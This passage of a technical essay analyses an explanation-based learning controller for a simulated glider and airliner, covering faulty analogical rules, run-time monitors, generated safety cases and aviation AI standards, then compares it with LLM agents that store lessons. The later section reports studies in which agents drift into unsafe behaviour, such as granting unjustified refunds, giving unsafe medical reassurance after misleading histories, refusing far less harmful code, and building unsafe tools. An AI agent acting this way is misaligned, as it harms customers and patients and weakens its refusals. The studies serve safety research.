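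The program still had to prove one step of the original proof by deduction, namely that the new value was smaller than the old one. No analogy could therefore produce a rule that raised the output, but a rule could still lower it when that was a bad idea.

### Whether the original reason survived

Timperley and colleagues describe the new rule in two incompatible ways. Their prose has the remaining height taking the place of the velocity sensor, while their list of analogies has the climb rate there:

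| Version | When it applies | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Original throttle strategy | The remaining height is the same as or smaller than the climb rate | The throttle |
| New rule in the prose | The ground speed is smaller than the remaining height | The remaining height |
| New rule in the list of analogies | The ground speed is the same as or smaller than the climb rate | The remaining height |

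The 25 rules published for the 10 Hz flights show that the program used the version in the list of analogies, not the one in the prose. All 25 fit the list. Twenty-four use the same word for ground speed and climb rate, and the other uses a lower word for ground speed. Twelve rules contradict the prose, even if equal words count as a match. The first rule, for example, applies when the ground speed and climb rate are large and the remaining height is small.

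The original strategy compared what the engine was supplying with what the route required, on the assumption that the two should be in proportion.

The new rule compares ground speed with climb rate, both of which describe what the aircraft is already doing, not what it is required to do. The rule still reduces the remaining height, but that height now has almost no influence on whether the reduction happens. When ground speed and climb rate are both small, both medium, both large or both huge, the published rules reduce the remaining height from every value between tiny and huge, so a glider with most of its climb ahead is treated the same as one that has nearly finished. The version in the prose would be even further from the original, because it makes a reduction more likely when there is more height left to gain.

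Timperley and colleagues justify the new rule differently, by the steepness of the climb, which is the height gained divided by the distance covered. A rule against steep climbs might well save energy, but people supplied this new reason rather than deriving it by analogy from the throttle strategy. The seven words are also a poor measure of steepness. On a scale that includes descents, a "small" climb rate can mean level flight. If the ground speed is also small, the glider is flying slowly and not climbing, yet the rules still reduce its remaining height.

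The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, the US aviation regulator's guide for pilots, provides a more basic reason to doubt the analogy. An aircraft's mechanical energy is

mgh + ½mV²

where m is its mass, g is the strength of gravity, h is its altitude and V is its airspeed. The throttle changes the total, while the elevator's main job is to divide it between altitude and speed. An aircraft at 6,000 feet and 100 knots has the same energy for its weight as one at 4,000 feet and 240 knots, and in principle a pilot could get from the first state to the second just by lowering the nose.

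Reducing the throttle saves energy directly, but reducing the pitch mostly exchanges height for speed. In its first substitution, the program discarded the facts that the throttle provides thrust and reflects power, which explain why the original strategy saved energy. The new rules could still save energy in the simulator because they worked through the throttle, but they might not have with a controller that really moved the elevators.

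The handbook also uses airspeed to assess an aircraft's energy, because wind changes ground speed. At the same airspeed and altitude, a headwind would lower the glider's ground speed and make the new rule's condition easier to meet. The test flights took place in clear weather, so they were unlikely to reveal this problem.

### Mixed results for the battery

At 10 Hz, the program learned 16 rules on the first flight and had 20 by the end of the third. The last rule in the published table comes from the 37th flight. The accompanying text mentions a sharp increase on the final flight, so the table may be incomplete.

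Timperley's thesis concludes that these rules generally made the glider less efficient. The later paper by Timperley and colleagues, which lists the same 25 rules, is more favourable and describes the gains as "situational". Both graph the remaining battery charge but don't state how large the gains or losses were.

Timperley also ran the controller at 6.6, 5, 4 and 3.3 Hz, with 50 flights at each rate. The paper leaves out the 3.3 Hz set. In every set, some flights finished with more charge than the baseline and some with less, and a number of flights did much worse. At 4 Hz the glider generally saved energy, but it lost a significant amount in the later flights. Timperley suggests that the rules learned early in this set were more useful than those learned later. That would fit the way the system worked, since it never removed rules and a bad one could affect every later flight.

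No rate was clearly the best. Because the program learned a different set of rules each time, we can't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the rules. Flying one fixed set of rules at every rate would have avoided this problem. Timperley and colleagues suggest that higher rates may be better because frequent reductions keep the aircraft out of situations that require more rules. However, they also report that the program learned more rules at the higher rates, with the most at 6.6 Hz.

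Timperley treats each flight that beat the baseline as a sign that analogy can produce useful rules. This is weak evidence because the flights varied anyway, so about half would have beaten a typical baseline flight even if the rules had made no difference. The early flights at 4 Hz are more persuasive because most of them improved, but they belong to a single sequence in which each flight inherited the previous flight's rules.

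### How the rules wasted energy

Timperley attributes the losses at 10 Hz to the glider flying much lower between about 5.5 and 7 minutes into the flight, which lengthened its path to the last checkpoint. Using less power saves energy only if the flight doesn't take much longer. For example, if average power falls by 10% but the flight takes 15% longer, the glider uses 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 times as much energy, or 3.5% more.

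The rules also made the beginning of the steep climb much shallower, but the glider then climbed steeply anyway. The throttle fluctuated more as well, which may have added to the distance.

Many of the rules had no effect on their own, because the automatic throttle responded only to whether the remaining height was positive or negative. Suppose this figure has ranged from −500 to 1,000 feet, so the words are 250 feet apart and "small" means zero. The glider is 750 feet below its next checkpoint. A rule that reduces the figure from 750 to 500 doesn't change the throttle, so it would seem harmless if tested alone. A second rule that reduces the figure from 500 to 250 doesn't change the throttle either. But if two more rules reduce it to zero and then to −250, the power goes off completely, although the glider still has 750 feet to climb.

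Some of the later rules needed fewer steps. Four of the five rules learned after the third flight repeat the conditions of earlier rules but make larger cuts. One takes the remaining height from medium straight to none, in this example from 250 feet to −500. The theory allowed this, as it had in the airliner test.

Timperley suggests measuring the effect of each rule alone and of every combination of rules. With 25 rules, there are more than 33 million combinations, so testing them all would be impractical even in a simulator.

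Timing made the effects harder to predict. The controller both read and wrote the remaining height, and the autopilot wrote to it too. The learning program could therefore read a value the controller had already reduced and learn a rule for a situation the controller had created. If the autopilot restored the true value every tenth of a second, a reduced value could last for the controller's whole cycle at 10 Hz, but at most 40% of it at 4 Hz. Changing the controller's rate would then change both how strongly the rules acted and which situations the program learned from.

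The new arrangement also weakened the protection that the automatic throttle had provided in the earlier tests. The rules now changed the value that the throttle's commands depended on, so errors in the rules could lead to wrong throttle commands. Timperley acknowledges that the autopilot may no longer have acted as an opposing strategy.

Such conflicts, called feature interactions, also occur in systems that don't learn. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes a control system with a detector that looks for conflicts between features, such as when a drone's landing feature and other features command the drone at the same time. A resolver then relaxes one or more of the features' requirements and uses a model of the environment to find compatible actions. Timperley's system had no such step.

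### What could happen outside the simulator

Timperley warns that analogical rules could take an aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads it is meant to operate in. The experiment did not show this happening. The harm Timperley measured was a loss of battery charge, and neither the thesis nor the paper reports an accident.

The same mistakes could be much more serious on another flight. The FAA handbook explains that an aircraft whose drag exceeds its thrust has to descend, slow down or both. The glider descended, which would be dangerous over rising ground. If an autopilot tried to maintain height after the rules had cut the power, the aircraft would slow down and could eventually stall, meaning its wings would no longer produce enough lift. This might happen even in X-Plane, because when a target altitude is set, the autopilot mode only lets the aircraft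 pitch toward that altitude. An aircraft below its target might then slow down instead of descending.

The FAA lists poor management of altitude and airspeed as a contributing factor in the three most common types of fatal aviation accident, including loss of control and flying into terrain. None of the 25 rules has a condition on airspeed or height above the ground, so the rules could keep reducing the remaining height while either became dangerously low.

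## Keeping learned rules within their valid conditions

An engineer could add the two missing conditions by hand, so that the pitch rules applied only above a safe airspeed and height. But the next rule the program learned would also lack them, because it would come from the same domain theory. A lasting safeguard has to restrict how the program learns and keeps rules, or limit what the controller can do regardless of its rules.

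### Restrictions on analogy

Timperley's program uses analogy only as a last resort. Rules for components that the theory already covers, such as the throttle, therefore remain fully proved, and the program makes fewer guesses. Timperley and colleagues warn that the more often a program uses analogy, the more likely it is to reach a false conclusion. If each substitution had an independent 90% chance of being sound, a proof with three substitutions, like those behind the pitch rules, would be sound only 73% of the time.

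This restriction is weakest where the theory has the largest gaps. In the pitch experiment, it excluded nothing, because every proof depended on analogy.

Timperley and colleagues also suggest using each analogy only in the situation that prompted it. Their program does this with broader concepts such as "power source", which it doesn't add to the domain theory, but not with the fuzzy rules that come from an analogy. In the pitch experiment, these rules stayed in the controller for all the remaining flights and applied whenever three readings matched. A rule learned in calm air could apply in a headwind, because wind isn't one of its conditions. The program could record every detail of the original situation as a condition, but then the rule would hardly ever apply again.

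A third option is to keep the analogy and record its exceptions. Timperley suggests using flight data to add exceptions, and discarding an analogy if it never produces a useful rule. Discarding an analogy too soon could lose a relationship that holds in some circumstances. This may apply to the flights at 4 Hz, where the early rules seemed to save energy and the later ones seemed to waste it.

The program can record an exception only after the rule has failed, which is acceptable for a drained battery but not for a stall. It also has to describe the exception using the variables it has. Suppose a rule fails only in strong headwinds and the program has no measurement of wind. The closest exception it can express may be "not when the ground speed is small". This would block the rule during slow flight on calm days and still allow it when a fast aircraft meets a strong headwind.

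### Testing rules alone and in combination

Timperley proposes measuring how fast the aircraft uses energy while a rule is active and comparing this with a baseline over the whole flight. Suppose a glider normally uses 10 kilowatts. With a new rule, it uses 9.5 kilowatts during 60 seconds of climbing and 10.4 kilowatts during 90 seconds of level flight. The rule saves 30 kilojoules in the climb but wastes 36 in level flight, so an engineer could restrict it to climbs.

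This test detects only the kind of harm it measures, so a rule that lets the aircraft sink towards rising ground could still get an excellent score for energy.

Testing one rule at a time would also miss chains like those among the pitch rules, which is why Timperley wants tests of every combination as well. A set of *n* rules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, counting single rules. The table shows how long the tests would take for the 25 pitch rules if each combination needed 50 flights of ten minutes on one simulator running at normal speed:

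| Rules in the combination | Number of combinations | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 9 days |
| 2 | 300 | 104 days |
| 3 | 2,300 | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 12,650 | 12 years |
| Any number | 33,554,431 | About 32,000 years |

Each additional rule doubles the number of combinations to test. The glider's 32 throttle rules have more than 4 billion combinations, and the airliner's 41 have more than 2 trillion. Faster simulators would help, but not enough to test them all. Testing pairs is practical, but it would miss a chain of four rules that cuts the power only at the last step.

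Some of these chains are easy to find without flying. Each pitch rule depends on three readings, each with seven possible words, so there are only 7³ = 343 situations to consider. A program could start from each one and apply matching rules until none applies. This reveals a serious problem in the published rules. If ground speed and climb rate both stay at the same word, and that word is small, medium, large or huge, the rules can reduce the remaining height from huge to none in five steps.

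The check doesn't show how often this would happen in flight, because the autopilot may restore the true height between steps. It also doesn't account for how a fuzzy controller blends neighbouring rules, and it can't predict how the aircraft would respond. Engineers could still use it to decide which combinations to test first.

### Freezing the rules before take-off

Timperley recommends switching off learning during normal flight and using a fixed set of reviewed rules, because no trustworthy automatic check could approve new rules as the program learned them. The controller's response to any given readings would then be known in advance.

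Aviation already uses a similar technique called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate a controller's settings, called gains, for each operating condition and store them in a table. In flight, the controller adapts only by looking up the settings for the current conditions. Timperley notes that developers have used this technique to certify controllers that would otherwise adapt freely.

The rules learned in Timperley's experiments, unlike a gain schedule, do not cover the whole range of flight conditions. The strategy allows a throttle reduction in 168 combinations of words. The glider's rules cover 32 of these and the airliner's cover 37, about a fifth in each case. In the others, the automatic throttle acts alone.

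The program could instead build a proof for each of the 168 combinations before the first flight. Timperley sees an advantage in learning only from situations that occur, because the rule set stays small and shows how operators have used the aircraft. For a safety review, though, the full set would be more informative, because it would include rules for situations that never came up in the test flights, such as a steep climb over a ridge.

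Freezing the rules prevents new mistakes during a flight but doesn't fix existing ones, so the airliner's conflicting rules would remain in conflict on every flight until somebody removed them. Timperley also suggests that learning might resume if the aircraft leaves its certified flight envelope, for example after a failure. An adaptive controller could be most useful then, but the simulations would offer the least guidance and the crew or operator might have little time to correct a bad rule.

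### An independent monitor with a simpler controller

Engineers can also limit the aircraft's behaviour without examining the learned rules. A separate monitor compares a few measurements with fixed limits. If the aircraft reaches a limit, the monitor switches from the learned controller to a simpler one that engineers have already verified. This is a form of run-time assurance, which ASTM International covers in F3269, a standard practice for aircraft functions too complex to verify fully by conventional means. ASTM published the standard in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

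The monitor has to act early enough for the simpler controller to recover. Suppose a glider must stay at least 200 feet above the ground and is descending at 600 feet per minute, or 10 feet per second. If the simpler controller takes 5 seconds to stop the descent, the glider could lose another 50 feet, so the monitor should switch controllers at 250 feet. At 1,500 feet per minute, it should switch at 325 feet. A fixed switching height has to allow for the fastest likely descent, so it will interrupt some slower descents unnecessarily.

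This safeguard works whether the cause is a false domain theory, a poor analogy or a conflict between good rules. To be independent, the monitor needs its own reliable measurements in units such as feet and knots, not the seven words, whose meaning changes with the scale. In the pitch experiment, the learned rules altered the height figure that the automatic throttle used, so a monitor using the same figure would also have had false information.

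The automatic throttle shared control with the learned rules throughout the flight, and no limit triggered a handover, so it was not a monitor of this kind.

A monitor cannot prevent harm it doesn't measure, so one with limits only on height and airspeed would have allowed the glider to waste its battery. The monitor may also act too late if the learned controller does something irreversible. For example, if the learned controller shuts down an engine that won't restart, the simpler controller cannot restore power, so the monitor would have to block the command before it reached the engine. Engineers must also check the limits and the simpler controller again when they change the equipment, although this should take less work than verifying every learned rule.

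### Turning a proof into a draft safety case

Certification also requires an argument that the system is safe. Timperley uses EBL to draft part of this argument from the proof behind each rule.

The drafts use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, with smaller claims, methods of argument and evidence below it. An EBL proof has a similar shape:

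| Part of an EBL proof | Corresponding part of a GSN diagram |
|---|---|
| Goal concept | Goal: the claim that needs support |
| Match with a rule in the domain theory | Smaller goal, or strategy: a way of supporting a claim |
| Match with an observed fact | Solution: the evidence |
| Precondition | Context: the circumstances in which the claim applies |
| Gap in the domain theory | Undeveloped goal: a claim that still lacks support |

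The program first redraws the proof in GSN. This shows why the rule follows from the strategy, but not why the rule is safe, so engineers write a second domain theory about safety. The program takes each statement in the proof as a new goal and looks for matching entries in the safety theory. Ordinary EBL stops after one proof, but this program adds every match because a safety argument has to cover all the relevant concerns.

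One of Timperley's examples is a rule from the glider's first flight: if the throttle is tiny, and the climb rate and remaining height are both none, set the throttle to none. The proof is short. The strategy allows a reduction because the climb rate and the remaining height have the same word. "None" is an acceptable new setting because it is smaller than "tiny". The safety theory then adds these claims:

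| Statement in the proof | Safety claim | Support in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the throttle to none | The reduction is safe because the aircraft can always climb | The automatic throttle competes with the rule; a study should compare different switching rates across the flight envelope |
| The strategy intends this reduction | The rule compares suitable readings | The readings approximate the gradient of the climb; this part needs more work |
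| "None" is one smaller than "tiny" | The next word down is a suitable setting | A study of how the width of the words affects the controller |
| The instruments give these three readings | Converting readings into words doesn't prevent the program from learning necessary rules | Safety cases for the sensors; simulations of the flight envelope |

The draft also asks whether each sensor exists outside the simulator, and notes that the system uses one simulator input in a non-standard way.

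Much of the evidence refers to studies that engineers have yet to carry out. The first claim, for example, needs a comparison of switching rates across the whole flight envelope, but Timperley compared rates only for the pitch rules on one route.

The draft is still useful because it shows reviewers which assumptions to check. Fuzzy rules don't include this information. If engineers change the equipment, they can compare the old and new drafts to see which parts of the argument have changed. Writing the safety theory also brings safety specialists together with the people writing the control strategy early, when mistakes are easier to fix.

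However, the comparison would miss some important changes. Timperley published very similar drafts for three rules, one from the glider's table and two from the airliner's. The program adds claims according to the wording of the proof, regardless of which aircraft the rule is for. It therefore uses the same argument for a small electric glider as for a passenger jet, namely that the aircraft can always climb.

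### How errors pass into the safety case

Timperley suggests that software could check whether a generated safety case is logically valid. Such a check can confirm that each claim follows from the statements below it, but not that those statements are true.

One of the airliner's conflicting rules shows the difference. It reduces the throttle from full to medium, which is three words down, because the domain theory counts any smaller word as "one smaller". If the program drafted a safety case for this rule, it would find "one smaller" in the proof and add the claim that the next word down is a suitable setting. The argument would match both theories but wrongly describe the reduction as a single word.

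The glider rule in the example would cut the remaining power to an aircraft that is already sinking, because a climb rate of "none" means a rapid descent on a scale that includes descents. The draft covers whether the words are too broad for the program to recognise useful situations, but not whether "none" means what a reader would expect.

Missing conditions are even harder to notice. The throttle proofs in the main tests contain no reference to take-off, so the safety theory has nothing to match. A reviewer could check every box in the diagram without discovering that the rule depends on a separate switch.

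The generated argument is therefore conditional, like the rule's own guarantee. It shows that the rule is acceptable if both the control theory and the safety theory are correct. Because the same control theory is used to produce the rule and to defend it, the argument isn't a second, independent reason to trust the rule.

Timperley acknowledges that the domain theory needs its own safety argument and that the method doesn't identify the system's hazards. Engineers could look for hazards separately by starting with a possible accident, such as a stall after take-off, and working out which rules might contribute to it. This would prompt them to consider take-off even though the proof never mentions it.

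### Why the analogical controller is not certifiable

Timperley hopes to reduce certification work by having authorities assess the domain theory and the EBL program instead of every rule. Their approval could then cover the rules proved from the theory. But there is no established method for certifying a domain theory, and rules based on analogy go beyond what the theory proves and could even take an aircraft outside its flight envelope. Timperley therefore describes the analogical controller as "not currently certifiable".

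The draft safety cases would not solve this problem, because the method has no special way of handling analogies. It could even make analogies look stronger than they are. In an explanation, Timperley's program treats the features that two components share as an operational condition, a point where the proof may stop. The equivalent in GSN is a solution, the symbol for evidence. The observation that the throttle and pitch commands both "control something" could therefore appear in the diagram where a reviewer would expect a test result.

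Timperley suggests simulating each analogical rule, setting limits on its effects and then making a conventional safety argument. The evidence for the rule would then come from the simulations and limits instead of the analogy. This could work for a rule that acts alone, but the pitch rules affected one another, so limiting each rule's effects would not necessarily limit their combined effects. A determination rule, in which an expert states what a property depends on, would at least give reviewers a specific claim to check.

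### Aviation rules in late 2026

The main guideline for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, which the European standards organisation EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Developers who follow it must show that their software meets its requirements, with stricter demands where a failure would be more dangerous. They may propose another way to demonstrate safety, but Timperley notes that they nearly always follow the guideline. When Timperley wrote in 2015, the guideline gave no clear way to show that flight-control software is safe if it changes its behaviour after deployment. A fixed table of fuzzy rules avoids that difficulty, although developers would still have to show that the rules are safe.

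EUROCAE and the engineering organisation SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to develop a standard for AI. One of its first publications, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why developers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. The committee's main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, will cover aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As of December 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

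In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. They cover AI that learns from data, including supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025).

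In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says it expects developers to show that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", the conditions in which they intend it to operate. Developers should also state what the system must not be used for. EASA encourages authorities to ask whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones. By this measure, Timperley's calm flights along a single route would support only a narrow domain.

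The preconditions of a rule learned by EBL include only conditions from the proof, so they can be an incomplete description of the rule's operational domain. The domain for the pitch rules, for example, would also need limits on wind, airspeed and height above the ground. Describing a domain thoroughly takes separate work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a process for doing so and reports a test on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The process produced a more detailed description than earlier descriptions for the same use.

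EASA expects operators to monitor a deployed system for declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour, and developers to control changes to the system. The paper doesn't set out a procedure for approving a controller that learns new rules in flight. Under Timperley's arrangement, each new set of rules could be reviewed as a controlled change before engineers loaded it.

The EBL program produces the rules on the ground and never flies, so whether it must be qualified is a separate question. EASA proposes in its paper that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without this check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Checking a few dozen rules against the strategy is feasible, but full verification would also have to consider how the rules interact.

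EBL uses explicit knowledge and logical reasoning, so it is closer to symbolic AI than to the data-driven systems in the 2025 proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper, a non-binding guide for future rules, that adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. mefby's blog post on the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), explains that developers of symbolic systems would have to provide assurance about the knowledge base, including its correctness and completeness. For EBL, that means certifying the domain theory, the problem that Timperley left open.

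## When a language model writes the explanation

Experts need a long time to write a domain theory, and many recent AI agents work without one. These agents are programs in which a large language model chooses each action, such as clicking a link or running a command, and reads the result before choosing the next. After a task, the model can explain in writing what worked or went wrong, and the agent saves the explanation as a lesson for later tasks. The model doesn't change, so everything the agent learns is in the saved text or code.

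### From a finished task to a stored lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a typical design, in which each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer piece of advice. Their system works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as finding an order on a shopping website.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without a correct answer to compare it with.
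3. The model writes several lessons. Successes provide strategies to repeat, and failures provide mistakes to avoid.
4. When a new task arrives, the system searches for the past tasks whose descriptions are closest in meaning and adds their lessons to the model's instructions.

The lessons raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps. The gains in success rate are net of any tasks that the lessons made worse.

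Other agents save code or "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and checklists. People also write and share skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compares matched runs with and without skills. More reliable procedures accounted for 65.7% of the benefit, and new facts for 4.5%. EBL similarly mostly makes existing knowledge easier to use.

### How a written explanation differs from a proof

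*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with EBL and cites Mitchell and colleagues and DeJong and Mooney as the source of explaining first and then generalising. Its agent answers questions with software tools and learns from its failures. In one case, the agent had to find the first name of the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It queried a tool for the maternal grandfather directly, and the tool found no data. A language model compared this attempt with a correct one, explained the mistake and removed the details specific to the question. The resulting rule was to look up the intermediate relatives one at a time whenever a question involves a specific family relationship.

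For the other systems in this section, the parallel with EBL is an inference from how they work.

| Step | EBL | RIMRULE | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with an example | A case that satisfies the goal concept | A failed attempt and a correct one | An attempt that a model judges to be a success or failure |
| Use background knowledge | A written domain theory | The model's own knowledge and descriptions of the tools | The model's own knowledge |
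| Explain | A proof | A short written analysis | A written rationale |
| Generalise | Keep the conditions that the proof used | Tell the model to leave out anything specific to one question or tool | Have the model leave out low-level details |
| Decide when the rule applies | Check every precondition | Match the type of tool, then rank rules by similarity | Rank past tasks by similarity |

A language model has to select the relevant details without a proof, and its explanation may omit some that the conclusion depends on. The model's broad knowledge can help it add sensible conditions that no expert wrote down. For example, its explanation might rule out putting a heavy crate on a glass table, even if nobody had recorded that the table was fragile. However, engineers cannot inspect this knowledge in advance or trace a bad rule to one false statement in it.

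RIMRULE keeps a new rule only if it improves the agent's performance on the question it came from. The program then tries to make the whole set of rules shorter without losing its benefits, by minimising

α × (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

where n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the penalty for length. The program can delete a rule, or broaden a rule about one tool to cover a whole category of tools, if this lowers the total.

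With the final rules, the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.2, rose from 26.5% to 31.1% on one set of questions, and from 35.1% to 43.1% on questions that required tools that did not appear in training.

All n cases in the formula are failures, so the formula doesn't count correct answers that a broader rule would spoil. PRODIGY's utility formula has a similar gap. In RIMRULE's tests, the gains outweighed any such losses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that rules could overgeneralise, and they rely on people being able to read, revise and remove the rules.

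### Similar tasks with different requirements

An EBL rule that is too narrow does little harm, because the program ignores it when its preconditions fail. Similarity search has no equivalent safeguard, so an agent that always retrieves the five closest lessons will retrieve five even when none of them fits. *SHIELDA* (2025) lists this problem among agent failures as "misaligned memory recall", in which the agent applies a correct memory out of context.

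Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, measured the effect with 11 models on long tasks involving apps, office documents and data analysis. Their agents saved skills as they worked and retrieved the five closest matches for each new task or subtask. The average success rates were:

| What each skill covers | No skills | Skills as text | Skills as code |
|---|---|---|---|
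| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Whole-task skills also hurt strong models. On the app tasks, they lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 68.1% to 58.0% when written as text and to 52.3% when written as code. Subtask skills written as code raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%. Whole-task skills did help in some cases. Written as text, they raised another model's success rate on the same tasks from 7.4% to 18.0%.

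A skill that summarises a whole task tends to keep details that only that task needed. Feng and colleagues propose a score for finding a better level of detail:

utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is the probability that a skill is closer in meaning to its nearest task than two random tasks are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's similarity is spread over all the tasks. Utility is the product of the two, so a skill that scores 0.9 and 0.2 has a utility of 0.18, while one that scores 0.6 on both has a utility of 0.36. When the researchers split a library of skills at the median score and reran the same tasks with each half, the higher-scoring half gave better results.

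The score deals with much the same trade-off as choosing where to stop an EBL proof. But it measures only how closely a skill's text resembles the tasks, so a skill could score well and still give bad advice.

Even a skill on the right subject can conflict with the details of a task. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 cases in which an agent failed with one skill but succeeded on the same task with another skill or none. Only 2 of the failures came from applying a skill to the wrong kind of task. In 86 cases, the skill was relevant but led the agent to do part of the task incorrectly, leave something out or run out of time.

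In one of these cases, the task was to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so its figures were 100 times too small. The method was suitable only if the task called for a ratio, and a search by subject would not check for that. Because the researchers selected cases that had failed, their counts show how skills cause failures but not how often they do so.

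### How one refund became a general rule

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the feedback it received. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The paper illustrates the problem with an agent that offers refunds to customers who haven't asked for them.

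In the terms of EBL, the agent had the wrong goal concept. It explained why the customer gave a high rating, when the question should have been whether the refund was justified. Its rule lacked two preconditions:

- The customer wants a refund.
- The company's policy entitles the customer to one.

The first condition was true in the original case, so nothing in the record showed that it mattered. The second was false, but the language model drew its conclusion from a good rating alone. An EBL program with the refund policy as its domain theory and "this refund is justified" as its goal concept could not have completed the proof, so it would have learned nothing from this customer.

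Shao and colleagues also wrote deliberately misleading histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, the history led a medical agent to reassure a gunshot victim and suggest deep breathing. The seven models they tested never acted unsafely without the histories, but with them acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat the histories as references and decide independently reduced this to 51.4%. These figures measure how readily models follow a bad pattern, not how often one arises in practice.

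Useful lessons can cause harm too. In another experiment, a coding agent saved strategies from fixing software bugs. With these strategies in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. One plausible explanation is that the agent didn't include legitimacy as a condition in the strategies because every bug fix was a legitimate request. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

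### Writing new advice for each task

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent that follows a faulty record can produce another faulty record, which then affects later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar cycle in which a mistaken written lesson affects what the agent does, the agent saves a record of its actions, and the model derives the same lesson from that record. The paper's data are consistent with this cycle but don't prove that it caused the repeated errors.

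Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that keeps records of its attempts but not the lessons. For each new task, it either uses similar records directly or has the model write advice from them, which it discards afterwards. They tested it with three models on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments. The average success rates were:

| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
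|---|---|
| Nothing | About 41% |
| Written lessons | 49.0% |
| Records of attempts | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

Stored lessons were therefore better than no memory on average, but worse than the records they were drawn from. In a more direct comparison, the researchers changed only whether the agent kept its advice. Keeping it reduced one model's success rate on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, and another's from 96.0% to 92.7%.

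Unlike EBL, this agent doesn't save its conclusions for reuse. It still made fewer calls to the language model on average than the agents that kept lessons or used only records. It sometimes used records without writing advice, and in some environments it finished tasks in fewer steps. New advice can also take account of the current situation. Discarding advice doesn't make the records safe, however. The customer-service agent stored only its past actions and their ratings, and still inferred a bad rule from them.

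### Testing stored code

An agent can test a lesson written as code by running it. The system in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) rewrites part of a finished task to use the new code, and adds the code to its library only if the agent then completes the task successfully. This catches code that doesn't work on the original task, but doesn't show where else the code is safe to use.

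Shao and colleagues give an example that would probably pass such a test. An agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, it missed ages and postal codes, which could help identify patients. The missing precondition was that no field outside the list could identify anyone. The tool treated every unlisted field as harmless, which is a form of negation as failure.

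The researchers also tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool, while the second involved a security risk. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool was unsafe or because they used a safe tool carelessly.

*SkillOps* (2026) proposes storing each skill with its precondition, a check on its output and a list of known failures. *Skill-Pro* (2026) also gives each skill a condition for its use, but in ordinary language that the agent has to interpret correctly.

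### Checking preconditions with a separate program

If the preconditions are in a formal language, a separate program can check them. *SAGE* (2026) does this for an agent in a simulated home, using about 250 lines of hand-written rules. For example, the agent must have found an object before opening it. The check doesn't use a language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same plan. But people have to write and maintain the rules, which brings back the work of writing a domain theory.

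*PSALM-V* (2025) reduces this work by inferring the preconditions. Before the agent acts, the system checks the first five steps of its plan and replaces any that break the inferred rules. If the system fails to infer a precondition, the check won't enforce it.

*SCALAR* (2026) uses an agent's successful attempts to confirm or correct the preconditions and effects that a language model proposes for each skill. The model bases its proposals on the manual for Craftax, a survival game. A planner works out which skills the agent must use first, and the agent learns each new skill by trial and error. The agent collected 1.9 times as many diamonds as the best alternative in a simpler version of the game. In the full version, it reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 9% of attempts, which earlier methods had never done.

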